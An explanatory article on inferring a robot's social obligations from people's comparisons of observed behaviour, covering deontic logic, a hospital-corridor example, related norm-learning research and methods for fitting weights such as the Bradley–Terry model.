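# Learning Robots' Social Obligations from Human Comparisons of Observed Behaviour

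## What a robot's social obligations are and how comparisons can reveal them

A robot that works among people usually has a task, such as carrying medicine from a pharmacy to a ward. People also expect it to observe certain duties as it works, such as giving way to someone who walks with difficulty or keeping a reasonable distance. Nobody has a complete list of these duties. One way to find them is to show people pairs of robot behaviours, ask which is better, and infer from the answers a formal statement of what the robot ought to do. This method comes from *Learning a Robot's Social Obligations from Comparisons of Observed Behavior* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021). It uses statistical learning to turn the answers into numbers, then derives duties from those numbers using deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

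### Tasks, obligations and norms

Engineers often call a robot's task its mission. A self-driving car's mission might be to get from A to B without a collision. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, a study of such cars, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) distinguish the mission from the car's obligations, which constrain how it achieves the mission and which it might violate.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas later gave a cleaner illustration in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which describes a drone carrying biohazardous material across a city to a hospital. The drone earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point on every other space, so the shortest route has the best expected score. These points encode the mission, but not the designers' wish that the drone stay away from a children's playground, where a spill would do particular harm. The designers could add a penalty for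 the playground, but they would have to choose its size, and the balance between rewards would become more arbitrary with every further moral conflict. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore leave the points unchanged and write a separate obligation to avoid the playground with a high probability. They require only a high probability because the drone moves in the intended direction just 70% of the time, so an absolute obligation might be impossible to meet.

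People expect more than safety. A car can avoid every collision and still drive in a way that seems bizarre or rude to other drivers, who may then react unsafely, as AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) points out. But the line between safety and ethics is not sharp. Abbas argues in Oregon State University's *'Moral' machines* that when we think a car is right to brake, we think so because braking prevents injuries, which is a moral reason. On this view, any definition of safety rests on some ethical code.

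In the abstract of a talk for Oregon State University's *AI Seminar*, Abbas gives examples of a robot's obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A care robot ought to look after the patient in greater pain (an obligation), may offer a mask to a contagious patient (a permission), and must not take gender into account when it decides about care (a prohibition). Shea-Blymyer's survey of the field in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that logicians usually define prohibitions and permissions in terms of obligations. Something is prohibited if its absence is obligatory, and permitted if there is no obligation to avoid it. In symbols, with O for "it ought to be the case that" and ¬ for "not", a prohibition on p is O¬p and a permission for p is ¬O¬p. So a method that finds a robot's obligations also yields its prohibitions and permissions, although "permission" in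 this sense may mean only that no obligation rules the action out.

Many of these duties derive from social norms, the rules of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm more exactly as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. The second condition separates norms from widespread tastes. For example, people expect one another to queue for coffee, but they don't demand that others put milk in it, even though many people do.

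Some norms, such as traffic laws, have an authority behind them, and an engineer can look them up. Social norms in the narrower sense rest on an often unspoken agreement among the members of a society, and no statute specifies how much room a delivery robot should leave a patient with a walking frame. A short list of general principles would not help much either. In initial research, Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people mentioned applied to only one scene.

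### Rules that a robot can break

A norm limits a robot's behaviour differently from a wall. An accurate model of the robot in its building contains no course of behaviour in which the robot passes through a wall, but it does contain some in which the robot cuts in front of a patient. A norm against cutting in makes this wrong but not impossible. Breaking a norm is sometimes excusable. Shea-Blymyer gives the example of a self-driving car that tries to respect stop signs but will run one if its brakes fail or if stopping would clearly be unsafe.

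Engineers commonly specify the behaviour of autonomous systems in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, in which □p means that p holds now and at every later moment. This operator is unsuitable for expressing obligation because norms can be broken. Since □p implies p, reading □ as "ought" would mean that whatever ought to happen does happen, which is false as soon as anyone breaks a rule. Suppose p is "the car stays in its lane" and □p is used to say that it ought to. Once the car has left its lane, □p and ¬p contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A designer would want guidance at that point, but the formula is useless for working out what the car should do next.

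Logicians have known about this problem for more than 70 years. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, brought it to autonomous vehicles with four sentences that a specification has to keep apart:

- The car will change lanes.
- The car can change lanes.
- The car sees to it that it changes lanes.
- The car ought to change lanes.

If a car slides into the next lane on a slippery patch, the first sentence is true and the third is false. If the car ought to move over but stays where it is, the fourth is true and the first is false. "Learning Robots' Social Obligations from Human Comparisons of Observed Behaviour" uses a deontic logic called Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU) because it can express all four sentences.

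### Why write norms down formally, and where the numbers come from

A designer might train the robot on examples of good conduct instead of using logic. According to Shea-Blymyer's survey, however, norms that are only implicit in training data are difficult to enforce, and there is no clear way to work out how changing the data will affect them. Another option is to put ethical considerations into the robot's controller as numerical penalties. This makes them explicit, but an engineer who lowers one generally cannot tell what the change means as a rule of conduct.

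When norms are written as formulas, an engineer can test whether they are consistent and derive what follows from them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas provide the most persuasive example. They translated into DAU part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a proposal by the chip maker Intel for how self-driving cars should behave in traffic. Under its rules, a car must avoid aggressive driving but may drive assertively. Intel had stated the rules in terms of equations of motion, without a logical form from which to draw conclusions. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas gave them one, they found that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident.

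However, logic does not supply the content of the norms. *Algorithmic Ethics* models a car as a network of states and transitions with a number, or weight, on each transition, and the car's obligations depend on these weights. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried two sets of weights on a model of a car entering a motorway. With a heavy weight on yielding, the car had an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. With the other set, not yielding became one of the car's best actions, and the car lost that obligation and was permitted to drive aggressively. The logic worked as intended both times, using weights the researchers had chosen to show the effect.

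If the duties depend on the weights, it matters who chooses them, and Abbas does not think engineers should. According to *'Moral' machines*, he and his colleagues do not decide what counts as an ethical choice, and see their job as providing tools that reveal a choice's consequences. In Oregon State University's *Houssam Abbas earns NSF CAREER Award* (2022), he says that communities define ethics differently and that people expect autonomous systems to "abide by the community's ethical principles". The weights would then have to come from the community in some way.

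### The 2021 proposal

The paper on comparisons is meant to fill this gap. It is about how to turn a population's preferences into a specification, a formal statement of required behaviour against which engineers can check a robot. On his page at Oregon State University, Shea-Blymyer describes the aim as "Democratizing the specification of ethical constraints for robots". The word "democratizing" makes sense because few patients or nurses have the training to write a specification in deontic logic, whereas almost anyone can watch two robots in a corridor and say which behaved better.

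Others had already tried to involve the public. Robohub's *What should a robot do* describes how the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, collected the views of users, industry, policymakers and academics on how robots should behave and fed them into a machine-learning algorithm. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), a robot called Pepper asks its human partner directly which actions are obligatory, forbidden or permissible in a given place. Unlike these approaches, the 2021 method never requires anyone to state a norm.

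Instead, the norm has to be inferred from preferences, which requires some link between preference and obligation. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), a paper on a different formalism, assumes that a norm imposing an obligation expresses a social preference for situations where people comply over situations where they do not, and that a norm granting a liberty expresses indifference between the two. If so, answers about what is better carry information about what is obligatory. Inferring obligation from preference is less secure than inferring preference from obligation, since a community may prefer something, like milk in its coffee, without demanding it of anyone.

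The method starts from a model of the robot and a set of its executions, each of which is one course of behaviour from start to finish. Respondents look at pairs of executions and judge which is better, and each judgement is a comparison. From the comparisons, an algorithm infers weights for the transitions in the model, so that the executions people preferred tend to get higher scores. Since every execution is made up of transitions, the weights also give scores to executions that no respondent has seen. DAU then turns the scores into obligations. Roughly, the robot ought to ensure whatever all of its best actions guarantee. Because the obligations are formulas, engineers can check automatically whether a particular robot conforms to them, and correct it if it does not.

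### A robot in a hospital corridor

Robots already deliver medication and laboratory samples in hospitals. Olson (2025) observes in *A Formal Theory of Norms* that such artificial agents cause annoyance and harm unless people give them a great deal of explicit guidance. Suppose one of these robots is taking a delivery to a ward and meets a patient walking slowly along the corridor. The robot can give way or go ahead. Each action has two possible outcomes, so there are four possible executions. The DAU term for an execution is "history", hence the letter h.

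| Robot's action | History | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | h1 | The patient walks on. |
| Give way | h2 | The patient stops to rest, and the delivery is late. |
| Go ahead | h3 | There is room for both. |
| Go ahead | h4 | The patient must step aside. |

The robot chooses the action, but which of the two outcomes follows depends on how tired the patient is and how much space the corridor leaves. Giving way rules out h3 and h4 and leaves both h1 and h2 open, so the robot can ensure that the patient does not have to step aside for it, but it cannot ensure that the delivery arrives on time. If it goes ahead, it cannot control whether the patient has to step aside.

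This limit on the robot's control affects what it can have a duty to do. In the motorway study, the obligation never to collide failed in almost every state of the original model, because another driver could always act recklessly and no action of the car could rule out a crash. Under DAU, an agent has no obligation to bring about a result that it cannot guarantee alone. The robot in the corridor could have an obligation to spare the patient, because one of its two actions guarantees that result.

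Whether the robot has that obligation depends on how people judge the histories, and their judgements may not all favour the same action. A respondent who compares h1 with h4 will probably prefer h1, where the robot gave way and nobody was inconvenienced. The same respondent may well prefer h3 to h2, because in h3 the robot went ahead, there was room, and nothing went wrong. Neither answer is a mistake, because the respondent is judging how things turned out, while the robot has to act before it knows.

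## What people are asked, and what other evidence of norms exists

Respondents judge how an execution turned out, so their answers depend on how much of it they see and in what form. A designer has to decide both before collecting any comparisons. People also reveal their norms when they behave well in front of a robot, answer its questions, correct it or penalise it, and researchers have built systems that learn from each of these alternatives to comparisons.

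### Designing the comparisons

The easiest way to present an execution is to describe it in writing. But a description like "the patient must step aside" gives only what the designer thinks important, and leaves out how fast the robot was going and how close it came. A video of a real robot includes the speed and distance, but also details that aren't in the model, like the noise of the motor or the look on the patient's face. This is a problem for the 2021 method because it attributes every answer to transitions in the model. If respondents dislike h4 because the robot in that video is noisy, the algorithm will lower the weights for going ahead. In a simulation, the designer can hold such details constant and show a collision that nobody could responsibly stage with a real patient. But respondents may take a simulated near miss less seriously than a real one.

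The designer must also choose between showing whole executions and short clips. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a care robot that should help a person only if the person's most recent signal was one of consent. If a clip begins after that signal, the respondent cannot tell whether the person consented to the care. Whole executions avoid this problem, but a single answer about a ten-minute delivery gives little indication of which moment decided the answer. The designer could start each clip at the last event that matters, but would need to know which events matter, and the comparisons are partly meant to reveal that.

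A respondent may find two behaviours equally good, such as h1 (the robot gives way and the patient walks on) and h3 (the robot goes ahead and there is room for both) in the corridor. If the form requires a choice, the respondent will pick one more or less at random. Over many such respondents, the result is an even split, as it would be in a community where half the people strongly prefer one behaviour and half the other. An "equally good" option distinguishes the two cases. It also provides evidence of liberties if, as the CP-nets paper assumes, a liberty corresponds to indifference.

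"Cannot say" differs from "equally good" because it means that the respondent lacks the information to judge. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle separate ignorance from disagreement by recording "unknown" alongside "yes" and "no". They then use Dempster–Shafer theory, a theory of evidence, to give each norm a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the support for the norm, and the upper bound is 1 minus the support against it. An interval from 0 to 1 means that there is no evidence, while a narrow interval around 0.5 means that there is plenty of evidence and it is evenly divided.

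Order can affect the answers too. Some people may favour whichever video they saw first, and a robot that cuts in front of a patient may look harmless after a video of a collision. Designers can shuffle the pairs and swap the positions of the videos so that these effects don't favour any one execution on average, though they remain in each person's answers. Designers can also repeat a few pairs with the positions reversed. A respondent who picks the first video both times has contradicted themselves, and the frequency of such contradictions is a simple measure of error.

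The number of pairs is a harder problem. With n executions there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the four executions in the corridor make 6 pairs, 20 executions make 190, and 100 make 4,950. At 20 seconds a pair, one person would need more than 27 hours to judge all 4,950, and people lose patience well before that. In the Pepper robot experiment in *What am I allowed to do here?*, the researchers limited the robot to three questions in each place because they expected that more would annoy its human partner.

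Respondents don't need to judge every pair. If a respondent's answers were perfectly consistent, a standard sorting procedure could rank 100 executions with fewer than 600 comparisons. Human answers are less consistent, so some pairs need repeating, but an answer about one pair also gives information about others because executions share transitions. A designer can save more effort by choosing the most informative pairs or by dividing the pairs among many respondents, although dividing them makes it harder to tell whether conflicting answers come from a mistake or a real difference of opinion. Having an AI model judge the pairs would avoid respondent fatigue, but its answers might not express the community's norms.

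### Learning from demonstrations

A robot that could learn norms by watching well-behaved people would not need a questionnaire. The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations to infer a reward function, a scoring rule under which the demonstrated behaviour scores highest. The robot then acts to maximise its own score under that rule.

Kasenberg and colleagues used their care robot to show where this can fail. At each time step, the simulated robot either gives care or does not. The person signals consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The robot's state records whether it gave care at the previous step and whether a signal has just arrived, but not what the last signal was. An agent that followed the norm perfectly supplied 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and a standard inverse reinforcement learning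 program inferred a reward function from them. Over 500 trials, the resulting robot acted wrongly in 30% to 70% of time steps, about what coin tosses would produce.

Kasenberg and colleagues accept that adding the person's current wishes to the state would solve the example, but argue that designers will not generally know in advance which parts of the past a norm depends on. Knowing that, they write, is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". This argument also applies to comparisons. The 2021 method gives each transition one weight, so if the model's states do not record the last signal, giving care gets the same weight whether or not the person wants it, and no number of comparisons can correct this.

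Their alternative is norm inference, which searches for a formula of temporal logic that explains the demonstrations. The search favours short formulas, and formulas that the demonstrator violates much less than an agent acting at random would. The second condition excludes trivial rules such as "the robot is either moving or not moving", which fits every demonstration but fits random behaviour equally well. Kasenberg and colleagues tried norm inference on a demonstrator that had no norms and was following random rewards on a 4×4 grid. In many of the 50 trials, the inferred formulas still produced nearly as much reward as the demonstrator's own behaviour. They did not run norm inference on the care robot because they expected the complex consent norm to make the search slow. The care-robot experiment therefore shows a weakness of inverse reinforcement learning, but not that norm inference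 would have done better.

A single formula cannot represent how a person trades one norm off against another. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, therefore assume that the norms are already known and infer how important each one is to the demonstrator. They first need a measure of how badly an execution violates a norm. They delete time steps from the execution until what remains satisfies the norm, and count the fewest deletions that will do it, with later steps counting for less. In symbols, the cost of execution τ under norm φ is

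Viol_φ(τ) = min_J Σ_{t∈J} γ^t,

where J ranges over the sets of time steps whose removal makes τ satisfy φ, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A robot that blocks a doorway for its first three steps and then moves off has a cost of 1 + γ + γ² under a norm against blocking doorways. The total cost of an execution is the sum of these costs, each multiplied by the importance of its norm. The algorithm adjusts the importances until an agent that minimises the total cost would behave as much like the demonstrator as possible. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that the badness of violating a real moral norm probably doesn't depend mainly on how long the violation lasts.

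The algorithm was tested on a 3×3 grid, with the agent starting in the bottom-left cell. The agent's two norms are to always be in the "good" cell at the top left and never be in the "bad" cell directly between the good cell and the start. Its moves succeed 80% of the time. The more important the second norm is compared with the first, the further the agent will go to avoid the bad cell.

| Importance of avoiding the bad cell, relative to being in the good cell | What the demonstrator does | True importances (good cell, bad cell) | Inferred importances |
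|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.82 | Goes straight through the bad cell | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | Goes round through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 |
| 9.5 to 14 | Goes round by the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 |
| Above 14 | Ignores the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 |

In the first three cases, the inferred importances reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the fourth, the algorithm gave some importance to a spurious norm of staying out of the good cell, and the resulting policy was wrong in some states.

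The inferred numbers are imprecise even where the policy is right. A better algorithm could not fix this, because every ratio below 1.82 leads to the same behaviour, so a ratio of 0.5 cannot be told from a ratio of 1.5 by watching the demonstrator alone. Asking a respondent to compare two executions could separate such ratios. Suppose the agent takes the detour through the centre in one execution, and in the other it waits for one step and then goes through the bad cell. The detour keeps the agent out of the good cell one step longer, while the other execution puts it in the bad cell for one step. Leaving discounting aside, the respondent's answer shows whether the ratio is above or below 1. No competent demonstrator with a ratio below 1.82 would choose either course, because going through the bad cell without waiting is better than both. Kasenberg and Scheutz come close to this idea when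 they suggest that a robot might pose new moral dilemmas to a person to learn more about that person's values. Their algorithm is still far from practical use, as its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms.

Demonstrations also have to cover the situations in which the norms apply. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues point out that a domestic robot should respect people's privacy when it enters a bathroom but has no such concern in the kitchen. One of their test cases is a robot waiter that crosses a party to reach the kitchen, serving guests who want something and trying not to disturb the rest. Even if each of ten guests either wants service or does not, there are 1,024 combinations, and no one could demonstrate good conduct in all of them. Guo and colleagues therefore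 infer a separate reward function for each norm, together with a function that estimates which norms are active in a given context. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of norms. This approach assumes that the robot's actions do not change the context, which is doubtful in a narrow corridor where the patient has to react to the robot.

### Mistaking the best action for the obligatory one

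None of these methods produces statements about what is obligatory. Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* extracts such statements from demonstrations with a simple rule. If demonstrators always take the same action in a state, the robot treats that action as obligatory there. If they take different actions, it treats those actions as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden.

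They tested the rule in a simulated supermarket where shoppers must respect one another's personal space, stay off other people's carts and pay before leaving. The first task was to fetch a shopping basket. The demonstrator was a program that had learned the task by trial and error, with a penalty for each violation and a small one for each step. From 1,000 of its demonstrations, the robot derived an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 relevant positions in the shop. A robot restricted to obligatory and permitted actions completed the task nearly every time from the start, whereas an unrestricted one took around 1,500 attempts to become reliable.

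But a shopper probably does not have 278 obligations on the way to the baskets. The demonstrator had learned to take short routes, so it usually took the same step from the same place. Scheutz and Little concede that the robot may mistake the best action for an obligatory one, and an inefficient action for a forbidden one. An efficient demonstrator never shows that two routes are equally good, whereas a respondent comparing them could say so. Comparisons do not remove the confusion entirely, though, because respondents may also prefer the quicker of two routes that break no norm.

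Scheutz and Little also wanted the robot to learn more general obligations. A second algorithm looks for places that several demonstrations share and checks which facts changed from one to the next. From two shopping trips, it inferred that a shopper should at some point have a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Only paying is clearly a social norm, and the rest is part of the task. The algorithm also cannot find norms that demonstrators follow the whole time, such as keeping a polite distance, because it detects only changes.

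Another limitation of all three studies that Scheutz co-wrote is that the demonstrations came from software. Real people sometimes break norms, and they do many things out of habit that nobody demands of them.

### Asking people directly

Researchers can ask people what the norms are instead of guessing from behaviour. Sarathy and colleagues first showed each of 100 people four pictures of everyday places, such as a library and a boardroom, and had them type in actions that one is allowed, forbidden or supposed to perform there. They then gave another 360 people a list of 14 actions for each picture. Seven were the actions the first group had mentioned most often for that place, and seven came from other places. The second group judged whether each action was permitted, prescribed or prohibited there.

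An open question can reveal norms that the researchers had not thought of, but it misses those that don't come to the respondent's mind. A list can remind respondents of such norms if the researchers have included them. Both kinds of question work well for actions that have a name but are little use for matters of degree. People know that a robot should not get too close to a patient with a walking frame, but few could state the right distance in centimetres.

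Researchers at Pennsylvania State University drove the Pepper robot to ten locations on their campus, two each of five kinds: bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each location, the robot asked about up to three of its six actions, such as talking quietly or walking, to learn whether they were permissible. The three questions took about ten seconds, far less time than showing a respondent three pairs of videos would take. Although the system can also represent obligations and prohibitions, the experiment covered only permissions.

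Pepper could ask at most 30 questions, and got answers for 24 combinations of an action and a kind of place. Six of these combinations received both a yes and a no, which accounts for all 30 questions. So every time Pepper asked about the same action in a second place of the same kind, it got the opposite answer. For example, talking quietly was impermissible in the first library and permissible in the second. The experimenter typed in the answers, so they do not measure how much ordinary people disagree, but they do illustrate that the kind of place alone may not determine whether an action is permissible. Someone might object to quiet talk in a reading room but not at the checkout desk, and could not express this in answer to a yes-or-no question about libraries. A respondent comparing a pair of executions sees the particular circumstances.

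### Correction and instruction

People often express a norm only when someone is about to break it. If a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!", it can learn that Casey owns the mug, that it should leave the mug alone, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. The example comes from *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018), which presents a system that learns all three.

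The system stores rules such as "forbid throwing away if owned by anyone". When a person forbids an action on an object, it searches for a rule that covers that object but none that people have allowed it to handle. When a person allows an action that a rule forbids, it narrows the rule. A correction can be ambiguous. If a person says "no" as the robot picks up a block that seems to have no owner, the robot might be wrong about the rule or about the owner. Under Tan and colleagues' rule of thumb, the system looks for new rules if more than 10% of the permissions and prohibitions people have given conflict with the current rules. Otherwise it keeps the rules and revises its estimate of who owns the object.

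They tested it in a simulation with 20 blocks, 15 of which belonged to three agents. The hidden rules forbade throwing away any owned block, picking up the second agent's blocks, and collecting red blocks. When the system had correct ownership information and the correct permissions for every block, its rules were right 99.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 94.5% with permissions for half the blocks and 78.7% with permissions for a quarter, compared with 58.3% for a system that treats everything as allowed. With so few examples, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones, even when they led to the right verdict.

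In another test, the system had to clear away all the blocks except where a norm forbade it, and was corrected after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average when throwing blocks away, while a system without norms would have made 15. Each correction required a mistake, which doesn't matter with simulated blocks, but a hospital would not want its robot to learn how to treat frail patients this way.

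People can instruct a robot before it makes any mistake. Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system that learns norms from English sentences and stores separately how common each behaviour is and whether it is permissible. From "People sometimes steal" and "You should not steal" it learns that stealing happens and that it is wrong. A robot that learned just by watching people would have difficulty with this distinction, because it would see only what they do.

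When instructions conflict, the system weighs them as evidence. In Olson and Forbus's example, a bus driver tells it that it may eat on the bus, two friends tell it not to, a stranger tells it that it should, and a sign says that it can. The system treats each source as 90% reliable and ends up with almost equal belief, about 0.47 each, that eating is optional and that it is impermissible, and very little belief that it is obligatory.

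In Olson and Forbus's evaluation, the system recognised all 100 sentences that expressed norms, wrongly found norms in 4 of 135 others, and correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. These conditions were easy, because the researchers had written or simplified the sentences and the questions closely matched them. The results show that the system can understand a norm once somebody has put it into plain words, which does not help with norms that people follow but cannot articulate.

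### Learning from penalties

A newcomer to a community often has no instructor and has to work out the rules from other people's disapproval. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether AI agents can do this. They place an agent in a simulated café, shop or similar setting with several other agents, and give it errands such as ordering at the counter, then leaving. The community enforces one hidden norm. Whenever anyone violates it, a red cross visible to everyone appears on the offender. The 50 possible norms are arbitrary, such as having to queue in a zigzag, so that a language model can't rely on what it has read about manners. After 200 steps of interaction, the agent has to complete new errands using what it now believes the norm to be.

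The best model Li and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5, finished its errands without violating a norm in 55.3% of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0%, but reached 90.7% when told the norm, so most of its failures came from not discovering the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. Human participants reached 88%, but this figure uses the best human performance on each norm, so it overstates typical human performance.

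The models learned mostly from their own penalties, less from seeing others penalised, and almost nothing from seeing others go unpenalised. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It observed others break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but did not revise it until it received a penalty itself. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

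Penalties in real life are also less clear than a red cross. A patient may frown because the robot came too close or because they slept badly. Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, finds that such involuntary reactions can still help predict what people want from a robot. But even a clear penalty shows only that a single act was wrong, not what was wrong with it or what would have been better.

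### When comparisons are the better evidence

Inferring a norm from comparisons is usually a waste of time if someone can state it in a sentence. A nurse can tell a robot to stay out of the operating theatre in a few seconds. Comparisons are also poor at revealing local rules that respondents have never encountered, such as who owns which mug. A penalty has one advantage over a preference as evidence of a norm, because someone who penalises a robot is demanding something of it, while someone who picks the better of two videos may only be expressing a taste.

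Comparisons are most useful where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot produce or describe it. A nurse walking down a corridor doesn't show how a robot should do it, because the nurse can catch a patient's eye, murmur an apology and turn sideways. But the nurse can watch two robots pass a patient and judge which left enough room, without knowing the distance in centimetres or being able to explain why one robot seemed ruder.

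Respondents can also rank bad behaviours. A robot will sometimes face situations where every option violates some norm, or where it has already violated one and must decide what to do next. Well-behaved demonstrators do not get into many of these situations, and would have to misbehave deliberately to show which violations are worse. The problem is acute for the supermarket robot, which would treat any place no demonstrator had been as forbidden and, if it ended up there, would have no guidance on how to get out. A respondent can say whether it is worse for a robot to block a patient's way for ten seconds or to squeeze past and brush the walking frame, without anyone having to do either to a real patient.

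## From comparisons to numerical values

A comparison gives only an order, but DAU requires a number for every history. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a value function to assign each history a real number representing its utility to all the agents, so the robot and the patient share one scale.

A designer who asks respondents to score each execution from 1 to 10 may get inconsistent scores. Kingston and Egerstedt say in *Comparing Apples and Oranges Through Partial Orders* that people's ratings are only accurate among things they compared at around the same time. A respondent might give a robot 6 in the morning and give the same behaviour 8 in the afternoon, after watching several worse robots. Comparisons are less prone to this problem because the respondent judges both behaviours at once, but someone then has to work out the numbers from the answers.

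### The robot as a weighted automaton

A weighted automaton is a network of states and weighted transitions. In the corridor, the robot enters a waiting state when it gives way. From there, one transition represents the patient walking on and another represents the patient stopping to rest.

An execution h is a sequence of transitions t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, each starting in the state where the previous one ended. The simplest way to compute its value is to add up the weights:

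v(h) = w(t₁) + w(t₂) + … + w(tₙ).

If the robot goes through the same transition three times, that transition's weight counts three times. The value of any execution is therefore a weighted sum of its transition counts. We get the counts from the model but have to infer the weights from the comparisons.

The corridor model has six transitions: giving way, going ahead, and the two things that may happen after each. To keep the example small, suppose the designer sets three of the weights to 0: those for going ahead, for the patient walking on, and for there being room for both. That leaves a weight g for giving way, a weight l for a late delivery, and a weight s for making the patient step aside. The values of the four histories are then:

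| History | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | The robot gives way and the patient walks on. | g |
| h2 | The robot gives way, the patient rests, and the delivery is late. | g + l |
| h3 | The robot goes ahead and there is room for both. | 0 |
| h4 | The robot goes ahead and the patient must step aside. | s |

In DAU, histories extend infinitely into the future, so a plain sum over transitions may grow without limit. A common alternative is to discount later transitions. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that earns 1 on every transition forever has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

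Another option is to score an execution by its worst transition. Suppose one robot makes a patient step aside, which has a weight of −2, and another passes three patients a little too closely, which has a weight of −1 each time. The first robot does better if the weights are added (−2 against −3), but worse if only the worst transition counts (−2 against −1). Choosing a formula therefore involves a moral judgement about whether several small offences can outweigh a larger one. The designer could show respondents these two executions and ask which is worse.

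### Fitting weights with inequalities

The most direct way to find the weights is to turn each answer into an inequality. If a respondent prefers h1 to h3, then v(h1) must be greater than v(h3). Since every value is a sum of weights, each inequality is linear, and standard software can search for weights that satisfy all the inequalities.

Kingston and Egerstedt used this approach to learn what people mean by similarity, which matters when a robot has to imitate a person whose body is very different from its own. In their demonstration, 13 people looked at photographs of nine apples, two at a time, and judged which was more like an orange. Kingston and Egerstedt described each apple by 15 features, such as its average colour, stem length and roundness. In the simpler of their two models, an apple's score is a weighted sum of its features, and a lower score means the apple is more like an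 orange. Each answer requires the chosen apple's score to be no higher than the other's. These features play the same role as the automaton's transition counts.

Setting all the weights to 0 satisfies these inequalities trivially, because every apple then gets the same value. Kingston and Egerstedt exclude this solution by requiring the weights to add up to 1. They also forbid negative weights, which would not suit a robot whose transitions may be either good or bad. Many sets of weights can still satisfy the same answers, especially with more features than apples, so they choose the set that makes the lowest value given to any apple as low as possible. This convention is reasonable, but the 13 people's answers don't support it over any other.

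The algorithm also saves computation by dropping redundant answers. If people prefer h1 to h3 and h3 to h4, the inequality between h1 and h4 follows from the other two, so the algorithm can ignore it.

The approach breaks down when people contradict one another. If 73 respondents prefer h1 to h3 and 27 prefer h3 to h1, no weights can satisfy all 100. Kingston and Egerstedt avoid this problem by assuming that their respondents tend to share the same opinions. A designer who does not want to assume this can add slack, which allows the weights to fall short of an answer at a price. For a respondent who prefers execution i to execution j, the constraint becomes

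v(i) − v(j) ≥ 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0,

where ξ is the slack for that answer. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the total slack as small as possible. The 1 is a margin, which ensures that setting every weight to 0 no longer satisfies the answers for free.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 respondents judge three pairs from the corridor:

| Pair | Prefer the robot's behaviour in the first | Prefer the robot's behaviour in the second |
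|---|---|---|
| h1 and h3 | 73 | 27 |
| h2 and h3 | 62 | 38 |
| h3 and h4 | 88 | 12 |

Let d be v(h1) − v(h3). While d is between −1 and 1, each of the 73 respondents who prefer h1 contributes a slack of 1 − d, and each of the other 27 contributes 1 + d. The total is

73(1 − d) + 27(1 + d) = 100 − 46d,

which falls as d rises. Once d passes 1, the 73 contribute nothing more and the slack of the 27 keeps growing, so the best choice is d = 1. The same calculation puts h2 exactly 1 above h3, and h4 exactly 1 below it.

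So the values are 1 for h1, 1 for h2, 0 for h3 and −1 for h4. Minimising the total slack in this example amounts to taking a majority vote on each pair, so a majority of 51 would have produced the same difference as a majority of 99. As a result, h1 and h2 are equal, so a late delivery gets a weight of 0, although fewer respondents favoured giving way when doing so made the delivery late.

### The Bradley–Terry model

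The Bradley–Terry model does use the size of the majority. It treats each answer as partly random and assumes that people choose more consistently when the difference in value is greater. The chance that a respondent prefers execution i to execution j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vᵢ − vⱼ))).

The chance is 50% when the two values are equal, 73% when i is 1 point better than j, 88% when it is 2 points better, and 95% when it is 3 points better.

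To fit the model, the designer looks for the values that make the actual answers as probable as possible. If nᵢⱼ is the number of respondents who preferred i to j, the probability of all the answers together is the product of P(i over j) raised to the power nᵢⱼ. This is the likelihood. Its logarithm is easier to work with and has its maximum at the same values:

log L = Σ nᵢⱼ ln P(i over j).

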